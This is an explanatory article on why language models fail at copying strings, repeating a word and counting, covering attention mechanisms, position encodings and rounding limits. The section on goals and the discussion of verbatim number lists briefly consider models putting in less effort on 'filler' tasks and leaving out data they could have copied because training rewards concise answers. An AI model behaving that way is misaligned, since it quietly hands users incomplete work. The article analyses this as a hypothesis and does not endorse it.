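# Why capable language models fail at copying, repeating and counting, and what the failures show about their goals

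## What a trivially specified task is, and three explanations for failing one

Large language models, the technology behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Their abilities are very uneven. On December 2, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a proof by an internal Claude model that settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. In a finite-dimensional space, every complex linear transformation keeps at least one line in place, meaning that it sends each point of the line to a point on the same line, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026). The open question was whether something similar holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and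 angles still make sense. Claude's proof shows that it does not, by constructing a transformation that keeps no closed subspace in place apart from the zero point and the whole space. The auditing project Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal version of the proof, and three separate proof checkers accepted it, according to *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026).

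A few months earlier, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had tested leading models on a simpler task in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*. The prompt contained a string made up of two symbols, such as 0110101, and the model had to write the same string again. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all got a substantial share of the strings wrong, although every string fitted easily into the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. On longer strings their accuracy often fell well below half. None of the three is the model that wrote the proof, so the two results do not describe a single system. But language models had reached gold-medal level in olympiad mathematics a year before Wen and colleagues ran their tests, which raises the question of why models with such ability still fail at copying. It also raises the question of whether these failures show anything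 about what a model is trying to do, or whether it is trying to do anything at all.

A task is trivially specified if a short instruction fully determines the right answer, a simple program can check that answer, and the task needs no outside knowledge. Examples include copying a string, writing the word "apple" 200 times and then stopping, and counting the identical letters in a row given in the prompt. A task can also ask for a change to a known phrase, such as completing the line "To be, or not to be, that is the" with the word "onion". The right answer is then "onion", even though the line usually ends with "question".

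A trivially specified task has a simple instruction and a result that is easy to check, though carrying it out may be laborious. Few people could copy four thousand random digits by hand without a slip. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) describe their own counting and logic problems as tedious for people but straightforward, which is also true of the tasks here. Such tasks are useful to researchers because they rule out the usual explanations for failure. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle may lack the fact, and a model that writes a poor poem may have understood the request differently from the person judging it. With a trivially specified task, the prompt contains everything needed, so any failure arises somewhere between the instruction and the output.

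### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that consists of a stack of layers. Before a transformer receives text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a single character. A model that receives a word as two tokens has no direct access to its letters, which matters even for simple tasks, so experimenters must choose their symbols carefully. Wen and colleagues used "a" and "b" in some of their tests because every tokenizer involved treats each as a single token. For models whose tokenizers tend to merge neighbouring digits, they replaced 0 and 1 with "000" and "111".

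The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. That vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to. Each layer has two main parts, attention and an MLP block. Attention gives each position a weighted mix of information from that position and earlier ones. In outline, the current position produces a query vector q, and every position up to and including it produces a key vector k and a value vector v. The weight on a given position is proportional to exp(q · k), so a closer match between query and key gives a larger weight. The layer scales the weights to add up to 1 and mixes the value vectors in those proportions. The MLP block then transforms the information at each position separately.

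Attention in this basic form compares the contents of tokens and captures almost nothing about their order. Transformers get that information from position encoding, which marks where each token is in the sequence. The usual kind is RoPE, which rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that grows with the token's position. Because both vectors rotate, the match between them depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

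After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same output. This is most reliable when the model runs on the researcher's own machine. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found some variation between runs in models reached through cloud services, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

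A model that writes token by token can be very accurate on each token and still often fail a task that demands an exact answer. Each token it writes stays in the text and becomes part of the input for everything after it. If a model copies each token correctly with a probability of 99.9%, and errors are independent, it will reproduce a string of 1,000 tokens without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37).

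Training gives the network its abilities in stages. In the first, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters so that it assigns higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a vast body of text. The quantity that training adjusts a model to improve is called the training objective, and it need not be a goal of the model itself. Post-training follows, and is meant to make the model follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes intermediate text before it answers. This changes the task of counting a great deal, because the model can number the items one by one in that text instead of carrying the total in its internal vectors.

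Researchers can examine those vectors with a linear probe, a linear formula fitted to predict a quantity, such as the number of items so far, from the vectors. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that point in the network, but the model may not use it to produce the answer.

### Humanity's First Exam

Recent models still fail some simple tasks, although much of the research on these failures concerns models that their developers have since replaced. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the best recent check, a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people, in families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The team ran 18 models on each question repeatedly. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly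 on a single try, and 100% when one success among repeated attempts was enough. When a model had to be right every time, across repeats and across all the variants in a family, the average for these five fell to 86%. The weakest of 12 representative models scored below 19% on this strict measure.

The team included a question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Because the questions were selected this way, the scores don't estimate how often models fail at easy questions in general. They do show that in November 2026 models still got some easy questions wrong, even though they could nearly always find the right answer given a few tries.

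The exam also bears only partly on trivially specified tasks, because most of its questions include images. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 questions combine text with an image and 228 are text alone. Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, and miscounted objects make up 23%. A model that miscounts mugs in a photograph may have failed to pick out the mugs, which is a different problem from losing count of letters in a row. The questions closest to copying and altered phrases are the 84 in two text-only categories, one on manipulating symbols strictly by rule, regardless of meaning, and the other on following instructions that require a model to suppress its natural output. Extra reasoning before the answer helped much more on text and symbolic questions than on pictures, so the purely textual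 part of the gap is probably easier to close.

Kelly and colleagues ask whether models fail such questions because they lack the ability or because they use it inconsistently. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction for people, between competence, what a speaker knows of a language, and performance, what the speaker actually says on a given occasion, including slips and unfinished sentences. The distinction also applies to other skills. A cashier who is good at counting banknotes may lose count when a customer interrupts and announce a wrong total. A small child who cannot yet count past twenty may announce the same total. The cashier's mistake is a failure of performance, while the child lacks the competence. An observer couldn't tell these apart from the wrong total alone, but usually could if each counted again in a quiet room.

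Repeated attempts serve the same purpose for models, and the jump from 86% to 100% suggests that most of the remaining failures in the best models are due to performance. The inference is less certain when the answer is a small number, because a model without the ability will sometimes guess it, and a measure that requires only one success in several tries will count that guess as ability. Luck does not help a model copy a string of a thousand symbols, which is one reason copying is a cleaner test than counting mugs.

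### Three explanations and what they predict

One explanation for a failed task is a mechanism limit, meaning that the network, as built and trained, cannot carry out the needed computation on that input. For example, attention weights add up to 1, so attention outputs an average, and the average of identical vectors is the same whether there are ten or ten thousand. A model given a long row of the same letter therefore cannot get the row's length from the letters' contents alone. Position encoding has to supply it, directly or through landmarks such as the marker at the start of the text. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that leading models copied random text almost flawlessly but often overran or cut short a long block of one repeated character, which is the kind of error one would expect from this limit.

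If a mechanism limit causes the failure, it should depend on the form of the input, such as its length, how much of it repeats, and how the tokenizer splits it. The text's meaning should make little difference, and neither should asking the model to be careful. The remedies would be a different position encoding, more suitable training, shorter pieces, or a reasoning mode that spreads the computation over many steps. Length alone is weak evidence, since even a constant rate of small slips ruins long answers. Stronger evidence is a fall in accuracy as repetition increases while length stays fixed, which Wen and colleagues found for strings of 1,000 tokens. The words "as built and trained" matter because the limit may come partly from training. Wen and colleagues prove that a transformer with only two layers and RoPE can in principle copy every two-symbol string up to a certain length, which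 rises with the size of its parameters. They conclude that training, and not only the architecture, steers models away from the reliable method.

Another explanation is a learned prior, an expectation about which text is likely, formed in training and independent of the instruction. If this is right, the network can carry out the operation, but the familiar continuation outweighs the requested one. Failures should then cluster where the right answer is improbable text, and the errors should lean towards the familiar version. Short tasks should be as vulnerable as long ones. Applying the same operation to unfamiliar material should remove the failure, and so should training on enough counterexamples.

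Malek and colleagues ran a test of this sort on models from 2025 and earlier. They took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words or numbers in each so that the answer became obvious. In one puzzle, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons live on an island, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, but proving it takes some ingenuity. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. The models did well on the original puzzles and poorly on the easy versions, often reusing steps from the hard solution. The team then rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with the same logic in a new setting. The chameleons, for example, became football fans changing allegiance. Every model did better on these versions. Memory of the famous puzzles, unlike inability, can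 account for that improvement. The puzzles require a little reasoning, so they are not trivially specified in the strict sense, but the same comparison is the right one for phrases and strings.

The remaining explanation treats the failure as evidence about the model's goals. In its modest version, the model has the ability but does not apply it to the goal it was given, so its behaviour is only weakly directed at that goal. In the bolder version, the behaviour serves some other end, such as producing text that looks plausible or that a human rater would approve of. Both versions require that the model have the ability, because failing at a task it cannot do is not evidence about whether it wanted to do it. If this explanation is right, failures will occur on inputs the model can demonstrably handle, and they will vary with conditions that affect the goal, such as the stakes, the reward and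 the stated purpose of the task. Changing those conditions should remove the failure without adding any new ability.

Suppose a model copies a string perfectly when the prompt calls it a password but makes mistakes when the prompt calls it filler. A mechanism limit does not explain the difference, because the string is the same in both cases. The model may be putting in less effort on filler, but a learned prior could also produce the difference if training text about passwords tends to contain exact copies and text about filler does not. Turning on reasoning mode does not clearly separate the explanations either. It gives the network more steps of computation, which would relieve a mechanism limit, and it lets the model restate the unusual instruction just before answering, which would weaken the pull of a familiar phrase.

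One failure can also have more than one cause. A model that has to write "apple" 200 times may lose count and fail to stop because attention has nothing to distinguish the repeated words by. The learned prior is needed to explain why it continues with "apple" rather than another word, since in ordinary text a word that has just appeared 200 times in a row is very likely to appear again.

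## Copying a string: how a model finds the next symbol

To copy a string, a model has to find the next symbol in the original at every step. It can do this by position, fetching the 57th symbol of the original when it has to write the 57th symbol of the copy. It can also use context, finding where the last few symbols it wrote occur in the original and writing the symbol that follows them there. Copying by position works for any string, as long as the model keeps track of its position. Copying by context doesn't require this, but it is reliable only if those last few symbols occur just once in the original.

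### Induction heads

Transformers learn to copy by context through a pair of attention heads. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra et al., 2025) describes how the pair works. In an earlier layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and adds that token's identity to the residual stream, so every position carries a record of the previous token along with its own. In a later layer, the induction head finds positions where this record matches the current token. The token at such a position followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and the head passes it on as the prediction. If a text has mentioned "Marlow Finch" and now reaches "Marlow" again, the induction head makes "Finch" more probable.

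Veitsman and colleagues also disabled these heads in models they had fine-tuned for copying (trained further on that one task), and accuracy fell to zero on strings without repeated tokens. Disabling a different set of heads, which the models used for copying backwards, did not affect forward copying.

Context matching can go wrong even on a string as short as 0110101. Suppose a model matches the last two symbols and has correctly written 01. In the original, 01 occurs at positions 1–2, where a 1 follows, at positions 4–5, where a 0 follows, and at positions 6–7, where the string ends. If the model continues from position 5 instead of position 2, it writes 0, then 1, and stops, producing 0101, which is three symbols too short. The model can also jump backwards. After it has written 01101, the last two symbols are again 01, and if it continues from position 2, it produces 0110110101, which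 is three symbols too long.

Longer contexts help, but matching three symbols still leaves 101 ambiguous, because it occurs at positions 3–5 and 5–7. With four symbols, every context in this string is unique and the copy is correct. In general, the context has to be longer than the longest stretch that occurs twice. A string that repeats one short pattern a hundred times contains repeated stretches almost as long as the whole string, so no context of a practical length is enough.

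Random strings rarely cause this trouble, and an earlier theory of copying relied on that. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy by matching contexts of n symbols. The guarantee holds when no stretch of n symbols occurs twice, so the error rate is at most the probability of such a repeat. For a random string of L symbols from an alphabet of D, that probability is below L²/Dⁿ. With 26 letters and a string of 1,000, a context of six letters lowers the bound to about 0.3%. With only two symbols, a similar bound requires a context of 28 or 29 symbols. Binary strings are therefore harder for a context matcher even when they are random.

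Jelassi and colleagues then trained a transformer of about 160 million parameters to copy random letters and tested it on strings containing duplicate stretches. Accuracy stayed about the same when the duplicates were up to four letters long and began to drop at five. A simple program that looks up contexts of five letters performed much like the trained model. The proof had assumed that strings contain no long duplicates, and the trained model also copied less accurately when they did.

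### Repetitive strings and the leading models

Wen and colleagues tested five leading models in June 2026: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus. They told each model to copy the sequence exactly and write nothing else. One set of strings came from Recursive-Flip, a procedure that produces two-symbol strings full of repeated substrings. The team drew 50 of these strings for each of five length intervals, from 128–255 symbols up to 2,048–4,095. In another set, called Imbalanced, each symbol had a 95% chance of being "a" and was otherwise "b", which gives long runs of "a" with an occasional "b". A copy counted as correct only if every symbol matched.

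All five models became less accurate as the strings grew longer. Output limits do not explain the errors on the Recursive-Flip strings, since the smallest limit was 8,192 tokens, about twice the length of the longest string. The team switched reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it low for Gemini, so these models' scores mostly reflect direct copying rather than what they could do after a long stretch of written reasoning.

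Another task, Python list conversion, more closely resembles ordinary office work. The model received 200 to 500 simulated sensor readings, separated by commas, and had to write the same numbers as a Python list. The readings came from nine kinds of regular signal, such as a triangle wave or a pendulum, and repeated every two to ten values. This is copying apart from the added brackets, and the scoring compared only the numbers. The models made errors here too, again on repetitive data.

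The team's repetition test separates the effect of repetition from that of length by keeping every string at 1,000 letters. They repeated a random base string of 4, 6, 8 or 10 letters to fill that length, then flipped each letter with a fixed probability between 2% and 30%. A block of m letters stays intact with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, where p is the flip probability. This is 92% for four letters with a 2% flip probability, and 35% for ten letters with a 10% flip probability. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus copied less accurately as the probability of an intact block rose.

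Context matching predicts this, but a learned prior could also contribute. In a very regular string the flipped letters are rare, and a model that strongly expects patterns to continue would tend to replace them with the letters the pattern predicts. A context matcher can make the same mistake. If a context occurs forty times in the original and the same letter follows it in thirty-nine of them, attention spread evenly over the forty will favour that letter. A score that records only whether the whole copy is exact can't separate these causes. An explanation based on goals is weaker, because the instruction was the same throughout and there would have to be some other reason for a model to try less hard on the more regular strings.

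### Why copying by position is awkward

An ordinary program can easily copy a string by position because it can keep a counter. In a model that uses RoPE, however, attention depends on the distance between two tokens, and the distance from the copy back to the original changes with the length of the string. If three marker tokens separate the original from the copy, the next symbol to copy is always n + 2 tokens before the last token written, where n is the number of symbols in the string. That is 12 tokens back for a string of 10 symbols and 1,002 for a string of 1,000, so an attention head that favours a distance of 12 doesn't help with the longer string.

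Wen and colleagues prove a version of this for very small networks. They show that no one-layer transformer whose position encoding depends only on distance can copy every string of up to five symbols drawn from a two-symbol alphabet. They also prove that two layers are enough in principle, because the first can compute each token's position relative to fixed markers and the second can use those positions to line up the copy with the original. This leaves open whether training leads a network to that method.

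The team's experiments suggest that how a model finds the next symbol depends on its training data, and that models usually mix methods. They trained small transformers from scratch on strings of 1 to 100 symbols. Models that saw only uniformly random strings copied such strings perfectly but did badly on imbalanced ones, as context matchers would. Models trained long enough on imbalanced strings copied every kind of test string almost perfectly. However, none of the standard position encodings let them do this on strings longer than those in training.

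Inside one small RoPE model, the researchers found traces of both methods. Some first-layer attention went to the markers around the string, which is a way of measuring position, and some followed the pattern of an induction head. In the last layer, attention went to the correct symbol but also, at regular intervals, to wrong symbols nearby. This happened even in a failed copy of 100 symbols, a length covered in training. On longer strings, the attention to the markers broke up once the copy passed the training length. This model had only three attention heads, so extending the conclusion to GPT-5.5 is a conjecture. It is based on the large models also becoming less accurate as strings get longer and more repetitive.

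### Giving text rows and columns

Wen and colleagues propose a remedy, 2D-RoPE, which gives each token a row number and a column number instead of a single position. A line break starts a new row and resets the column to zero. Half of each query and key vector rotates according to the row and the other half according to the column. If the original is on one line and the copy on the next, the symbol to fetch is always one row up and a fixed number of columns across, however long the string is. A single attention layer can learn that rule. In the experiments with models trained from scratch, a one-layer model with 2D-RoPE still copied perfectly at more than 1,000 times its training length.

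The team also pretrained language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary web text. Some models used RoPE and others used 2D-RoPE, but their design was otherwise the same. The team then fine-tuned each model on 200,000 examples of copying imbalanced strings of at most about 1,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of imbalanced strings that each model copied correctly at four lengths.

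| Parameters and pretraining tokens | Encoding | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million, 7 billion | RoPE | 97.2 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 2D-RoPE | 97.4 | 69.2 | 33.4 | 2.4 |
| 730 million, 15 billion | RoPE | 97.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 2D-RoPE | 99.4 | 74.6 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| 730 million, 100 billion | RoPE | 99.6 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 96.3 | 72.8 | 15.8 |
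| 1.4 billion, 28 billion | RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

At the length used in fine-tuning, the two encodings perform nearly equally well. Practice on repetitive strings therefore teaches a RoPE model to copy them, but the model mostly fails at twice that length and fails completely at four times. 2D-RoPE extends the range considerably but doesn't remove the limit, as the smaller models' results show. It also did little harm on other tasks. On common-sense questions, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 46.8% with 2D-RoPE and 45.9% with RoPE, while the smallest model did slightly worse with 2D-RoPE.

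The results on Recursive-Flip strings, which the models had not practised, are less consistent. For the largest 2D-RoPE model at the 1K length, the paper's main table gives 100% and its appendix gives 66%. Both figures are far above those for RoPE, which are 22% and 16%, so 2D-RoPE clearly does better, though it is unclear by how much. The 2D-RoPE model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, had just practised copying two-symbol strings, so the fair comparison is with the RoPE models that had the same practice. GPT-5.5 had no such preparation, so the results don't show that the smaller model is better at copying in general.

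Veitsman and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning did not remove the trouble with repetition in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, which uses another kind of position encoding. They fine-tuned it to copy strings of up to 100 tokens and tested it on strings of 101 to 200. It still copied perfectly when no token occurred twice, but less accurately when tokens could repeat. The same study found that language models copy better forwards than backwards, although in theory neither direction should be harder. Fine-tuning on each task largely closed this gap, so the preference for copying forwards seems to come from the text that models train on.

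2D-RoPE relies on line breaks. In text with few of them, the row number hardly changes, so the method differs little from ordinary RoPE. Replacing the line break between original and copy with another character removed most of 2D-RoPE's advantage. A variant called Auto-2D-RoPE, which learns from the text where to start a new row, still copied strings longer than those it was trained on.

### Ordinary text and long lists of numbers

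Wen and colleagues chose strings that repeat themselves, so we can infer little from their results about how often models miscopy ordinary text. Guo and colleagues found that leading models have almost no trouble copying random letters. In normal prose, too, a few words of context are usually enough for a model to find its place.

Veitsman and colleagues tested text between these extremes. Llama and Qwen models copied passages from recent scientific papers without a mistake, but made errors on paragraphs of about 500 tokens of scrambled Lorem Ipsum, a mock Latin filler text. Nearly every error began at an ambiguous token, meaning one followed by different tokens at different places in the paragraph. A two-head induction circuit would fail at these points. Lorem Ipsum draws on a small stock of words, so many of its tokens may be ambiguous, and the more there are, the weaker this evidence is.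 The contrast with the scientific passages also suggests that ambiguity matters, but those passages make sense, so a model has more than the last few words to guide it.

Programmers sometimes need exact copies of data such as cryptographic constants or calibration tables, where meaning gives no clue to the next digit. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) lists of numbers such as 56745205.12641613782888039275 and asked them to write Python code that contained every number exactly. One version of the prompt asked only for code that stored each number in its own variable, and the other also asked for code that added the numbers up. Each model made about 200 attempts at each list length, counting both versions together.

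On lists of 100 numbers, the average output contained 63.46% of the numbers, and 909 of 2,200 attempts were perfect. The average fell to 15.65% with 300 numbers and 7.12% with 500, and none of the 4,400 attempts at these lengths was perfect. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, got every list of 100 right. On lists of 500, its median attempt contained 205 numbers and its best contained 271. More than half of all attempts at 500 contained none of the numbers.

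These figures look much worse than any from the tests on binary strings, and context matching does not readily explain them. Long random decimals hardly ever repeat a stretch of digits, so a context matcher should be able to keep its place. A limit on the length of the prompt or the answer may have cut the lists short, since 500 such numbers come to at least 5,000 tokens in the prompt and more again in the answer. Haque and colleagues point out that the best scores cluster well below 500, as they would under such a limit, but they did not analyse the raw outputs and could not tell whether this was the cause. The differences between models also suggest that something other than copying ability affected the scores. On lists of 100, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was perfect in 94.5% of its attempts, while a Mistral model with 123 billion never was.

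Haque and colleagues mention that post-training may also play a role. If it rewards concise and helpful answers, a model may tend to shorten or restructure a long, monotonous list. This would be closer to an explanation based on goals, since the model would be leaving out numbers it could have copied. Their experiment does not test this idea. One test would be to ask for the same list in five separate parts. If a model copied each part correctly but dropped numbers from the whole list, it would evidently be able to copy the numbers, but a limit on length could also explain the result because the parts are shorter.

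Code with missing or altered constants often still runs, so programmers may miss the error. Haque and colleagues recommend keeping the constants in a separate file that the code loads, or checking them automatically against the original. Using a program to copy a string helps only if the program can read the data directly, because a model that has to write the string into a tool call is still copying it.

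## Repeating one word: how a model loses the length and fails to stop

A model writing a string of 300 identical letters can lose its place and still write the correct next letter until the string ends, whereas in a binary string it might write the wrong symbol. The only difficulty is writing the end marker, the token that closes its answer, after exactly 300 letters, because by then everything the model has written looks alike.

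A model can find the end of a random string by matching context, just as it finds any other symbol. But in a run of one letter, nearly every position has the same context, and another copy of the letter follows each of these positions except the last.

The tokenizer can shorten the run. Guo and colleagues point out that one of OpenAI's tokenizers turns 300 copies of "b" into 75 copies of the token "bbbb". The model then has to stop after 75 identical tokens. Other lengths can leave a shorter token at the edge of the run, which the model may use as a landmark.

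### Overruns, truncations and empty answers

Guo and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 copy strings of 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 lowercase letters. Some strings were random, some consisted of blocks of one repeated letter that averaged about 100 letters each, and some repeated a single letter throughout. Each model had 50 trials per length and type of string. A program scored the answers leniently, removing quotation marks, labels and spaces before comparing them with the originals. The models were nearly perfect on random strings but often failed on the other two types.

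Qwen3.5 failed in different ways on strings of 300 identical letters. In one answer it wrote far too many letters, in another it stopped early, and in a third it wrote nothing. It gave an empty answer in 69 of 250 trials with identical letters and in 43 of 250 with blocks, but never with random strings. A model that had only lost count would still write something, so the empty answers may have another cause.

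Some systems apply a repetition penalty, which makes a token less likely once it has appeared and could end a long run of repeats early. Guo and colleagues switched it off for Qwen3.5. Such penalties can also damage text that needs repetition. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* that a strong penalty made one of Google's Gemma 4 models invent programming commands because the correct ones had already appeared.

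In *Repetition, Not Length*, a study of text-to-speech models, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) separate repetition from length more strictly. They gave six models sentences such as "The dog was very … big", with one word repeated up to 32 times in the gap, and paired each sentence with another of the same length in which no word followed itself. With six or more repetitions, the models spoke the right number of words in 94.3% of the varied sentences but only 18.2% of the repetitive ones. With eight or more repetitions, 51.3% of the recordings contained too few words or broke off, and 36.3% contained too many or looped.

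Four of these models also received longer requests, and they spoke fewer copies as the requested number rose. The median recording had 25 copies of a word when the text contained 48, and 17 when it contained 128. Repetition also caused errors when no word appeared twice in a row. The models got 47.9% of sentences exactly right when two words alternated, compared with 10.4% for a single repeated word and 93.1% for a cycle of eight words.

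These are speech models, so the figures do not carry over directly to written text. But three of the six are built on Llama language models and generate audio tokens one after another, much as a chatbot generates words. VITS, an older speech model, did no worse on repetitive sentences than on varied ones. It assigns a duration to every input token, so it has less need to track how many copies it has already spoken.

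Some of the overruns could come from a learned expectation that a repeated word will keep repeating. *When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) measured the probability that three models gave to one more copy of a word directly after a block of copies. This probability rose with the number of copies in the block and levelled off at about 20. Such an expectation makes stopping harder, but it can't explain why a model stops too early.

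### How rounding erases the length

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proposed an earlier theory of these failures in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*. They compared a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. As the sequences grow, the extra token changes the attention average less and less. If information about position fades with distance, the final vectors of the two sequences come arbitrarily close. Computers store these vectors with limited precision, so at some length the vectors become equal and the model has to respond to both sequences identically. Barbero and colleagues call this representational collapse. In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, the difference between the vectors was close to the limit of precision after about 50 repeated digits.

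They also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long string of ones ending in a zero. At around 300 digits, the model began to answer "one". Telling it that the digit was not necessarily a 1 improved its answers considerably. The hint gave no information about the particular string, so some trace of the zero must have survived when the hint helped, which is hard to reconcile with a complete collapse at those lengths.

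For a narrower class of models, Guo and colleagues prove the stronger result that beyond a certain length, one more repeated token changes nothing. The proof starts from the fact that computers round after each addition. Attention computes two sums, one of the weights and one of the weighted value vectors, and divides the second by the first. In bfloat16, a number format common in language models, a number has eight significant binary digits. Every whole number up to 256 fits, but just above 256 only even numbers do. A program that keeps adding 1 reaches 256, rounds 257 back down to 256, and stays there. In any format with p bits, a sum that grows by the same amount each time must stop changing after at most 2ᵖ additions, because the format has no more than 2ᵖ different values.

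Now take a transformer whose only information about position is a penalty on attention to distant tokens, and suppose that the penalty stops growing beyond a certain distance. The model has written a long run of "a" and is processing the latest one. Attention adds up the contributions of all the tokens from left to right:

1. The prompt and the beginning of the run contribute the same amounts however long the run becomes.
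2. The long middle part of the run consists of tokens with identical vectors and identical penalties, so each adds the same amount, and eventually the sums stall.
3. The most recent tokens always lie at the same distances from the latest one, so their contributions don't change either.

When the model writes another "a", only the middle part grows. If the sums have already stopped changing, the new token gets the same vector as the one before it. The next layer then receives identical vectors, so the same argument applies there at a somewhat longer run. If κₗ is the run length beyond which all vectors in layer ℓ are equal, then κₗ ≤ κₗ₋₁ + nₗ + 2ᵖ, where nₗ is the distance at which the penalties in layer ℓ become constant. Once the run is longer than κ for the last layer, the predictions are equal too.

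This means that a model copying a long enough run of "a"s cannot both finish the copy and stop. If it correctly predicts the last "a", it makes the same prediction one token later, so under greedy decoding it writes "a" again and continues until it reaches its length limit. Making the vectors longer does not help.

The guarantee applies only to very long runs. For a model with 32 layers, 16-bit numbers and no position encoding, the bound is 32 × 2¹⁶, or about two million tokens. Sums can stall much sooner, as the example with 256 shows, but the theorem does not predict when a particular model will fail. It also assumes that the computer adds strictly from left to right, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether it holds for other orders of addition.

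The theorem covers transformers without position encoding and two versions of ALiBi, a method that lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance. One version computes this penalty by repeated addition with rounding, so the penalty eventually stops growing. The other, Hard-ALiBi, restricts some heads to a short window of recent tokens. The theorem does not cover RoPE, because RoPE's rotation keeps changing the attention score between two tokens as the distance grows.

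RoPE models still fail in practice. Guo and colleagues trained six-layer transformers solely to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters. In a tenth of the training strings, every letter was the same. The table shows the percentage of strings just under 2,000 letters long that the models copied exactly, averaged over three training runs. Sinusoidal encoding is an older method that adds a pattern of waves to each token's vector. The team adapted VO-rotation, an existing method, for copying and used it in a model with only two layers.

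| Position encoding | Random letters | Long blocks | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| RoPE | 97.2 | 80.9 | 25.7 |
| ALiBi | 99.7 | 92.7 | 12.2 |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100.0 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| Sinusoidal | 96.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| VO-rotation | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Of the failing methods, the theorem covers only Hard-ALiBi and the absence of any encoding, since this ALiBi model computed its penalty directly. Rounding in the attention sums is therefore at most a partial explanation. The standard deviation between the three RoPE runs was 36.7 percentage points, more than their average, so some runs evidently learned to stop much better than others with the same architecture. For RoPE, at least, the limit depends on what the model happens to learn in training.

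Borodin and colleagues looked for a similar collapse in their speech models and did not find it. In the five they measured, small differences between internal states grew from one repetition to the next. Repetitive text did produce new states more slowly, at about 46% of the rate for varied text. Barbero and colleagues had found that adding a comma after every third digit kept Gemma's internal vectors apart. In the speech models, a comma between repetitions did not improve the count.

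### Storing position as remainders

RoPE and ALiBi change only how much attention each token receives. In a run of identical tokens, they can therefore convey position only through the share of attention that goes to tokens outside the run, such as the start marker.

VO-rotation, which Jianlin Su described in 2025, rotates the value vectors before attention mixes them and rotates the result afterwards. If a head attends only to the start marker, its output is rotated by an angle that depends on the distance to that marker. Guo and colleagues choose angles that complete a full circle after a small prime number of tokens. A head with period 5 therefore records the remainder when the distance is divided by 5, much as a clock shows the hour but not the day.

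Their trained model has four such heads, with periods 5, 7, 11 and 13. At a distance of 100 tokens from the landmark, the remainders are 0, 2, 1 and 9. No other distance below 5,005 gives the same four numbers. This follows from the Chinese remainder theorem, because 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005. The proof that the method works for any chosen maximum length uses as many primes, starting from 2, as that length requires.

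The first layer measures every position in the original from the start marker, and every position in the copy from the cue to begin copying. Suppose the model has written 100 letters. The second layer raises each remainder by one, which gives 1, 3, 2 and 10, and looks for the earlier position with those remainders. If the original is longer than 100 letters, the 101st letter is at that position. If the original has exactly 100 letters, its closing marker is there instead, and the model stops. The model therefore uses the same lookup to stop as it does to find each letter, as a context matcher does on a random string.

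The method also tolerates coarse rounding, because even the head with period 13 only has to distinguish 13 directions, spaced nearly 28 degrees apart.

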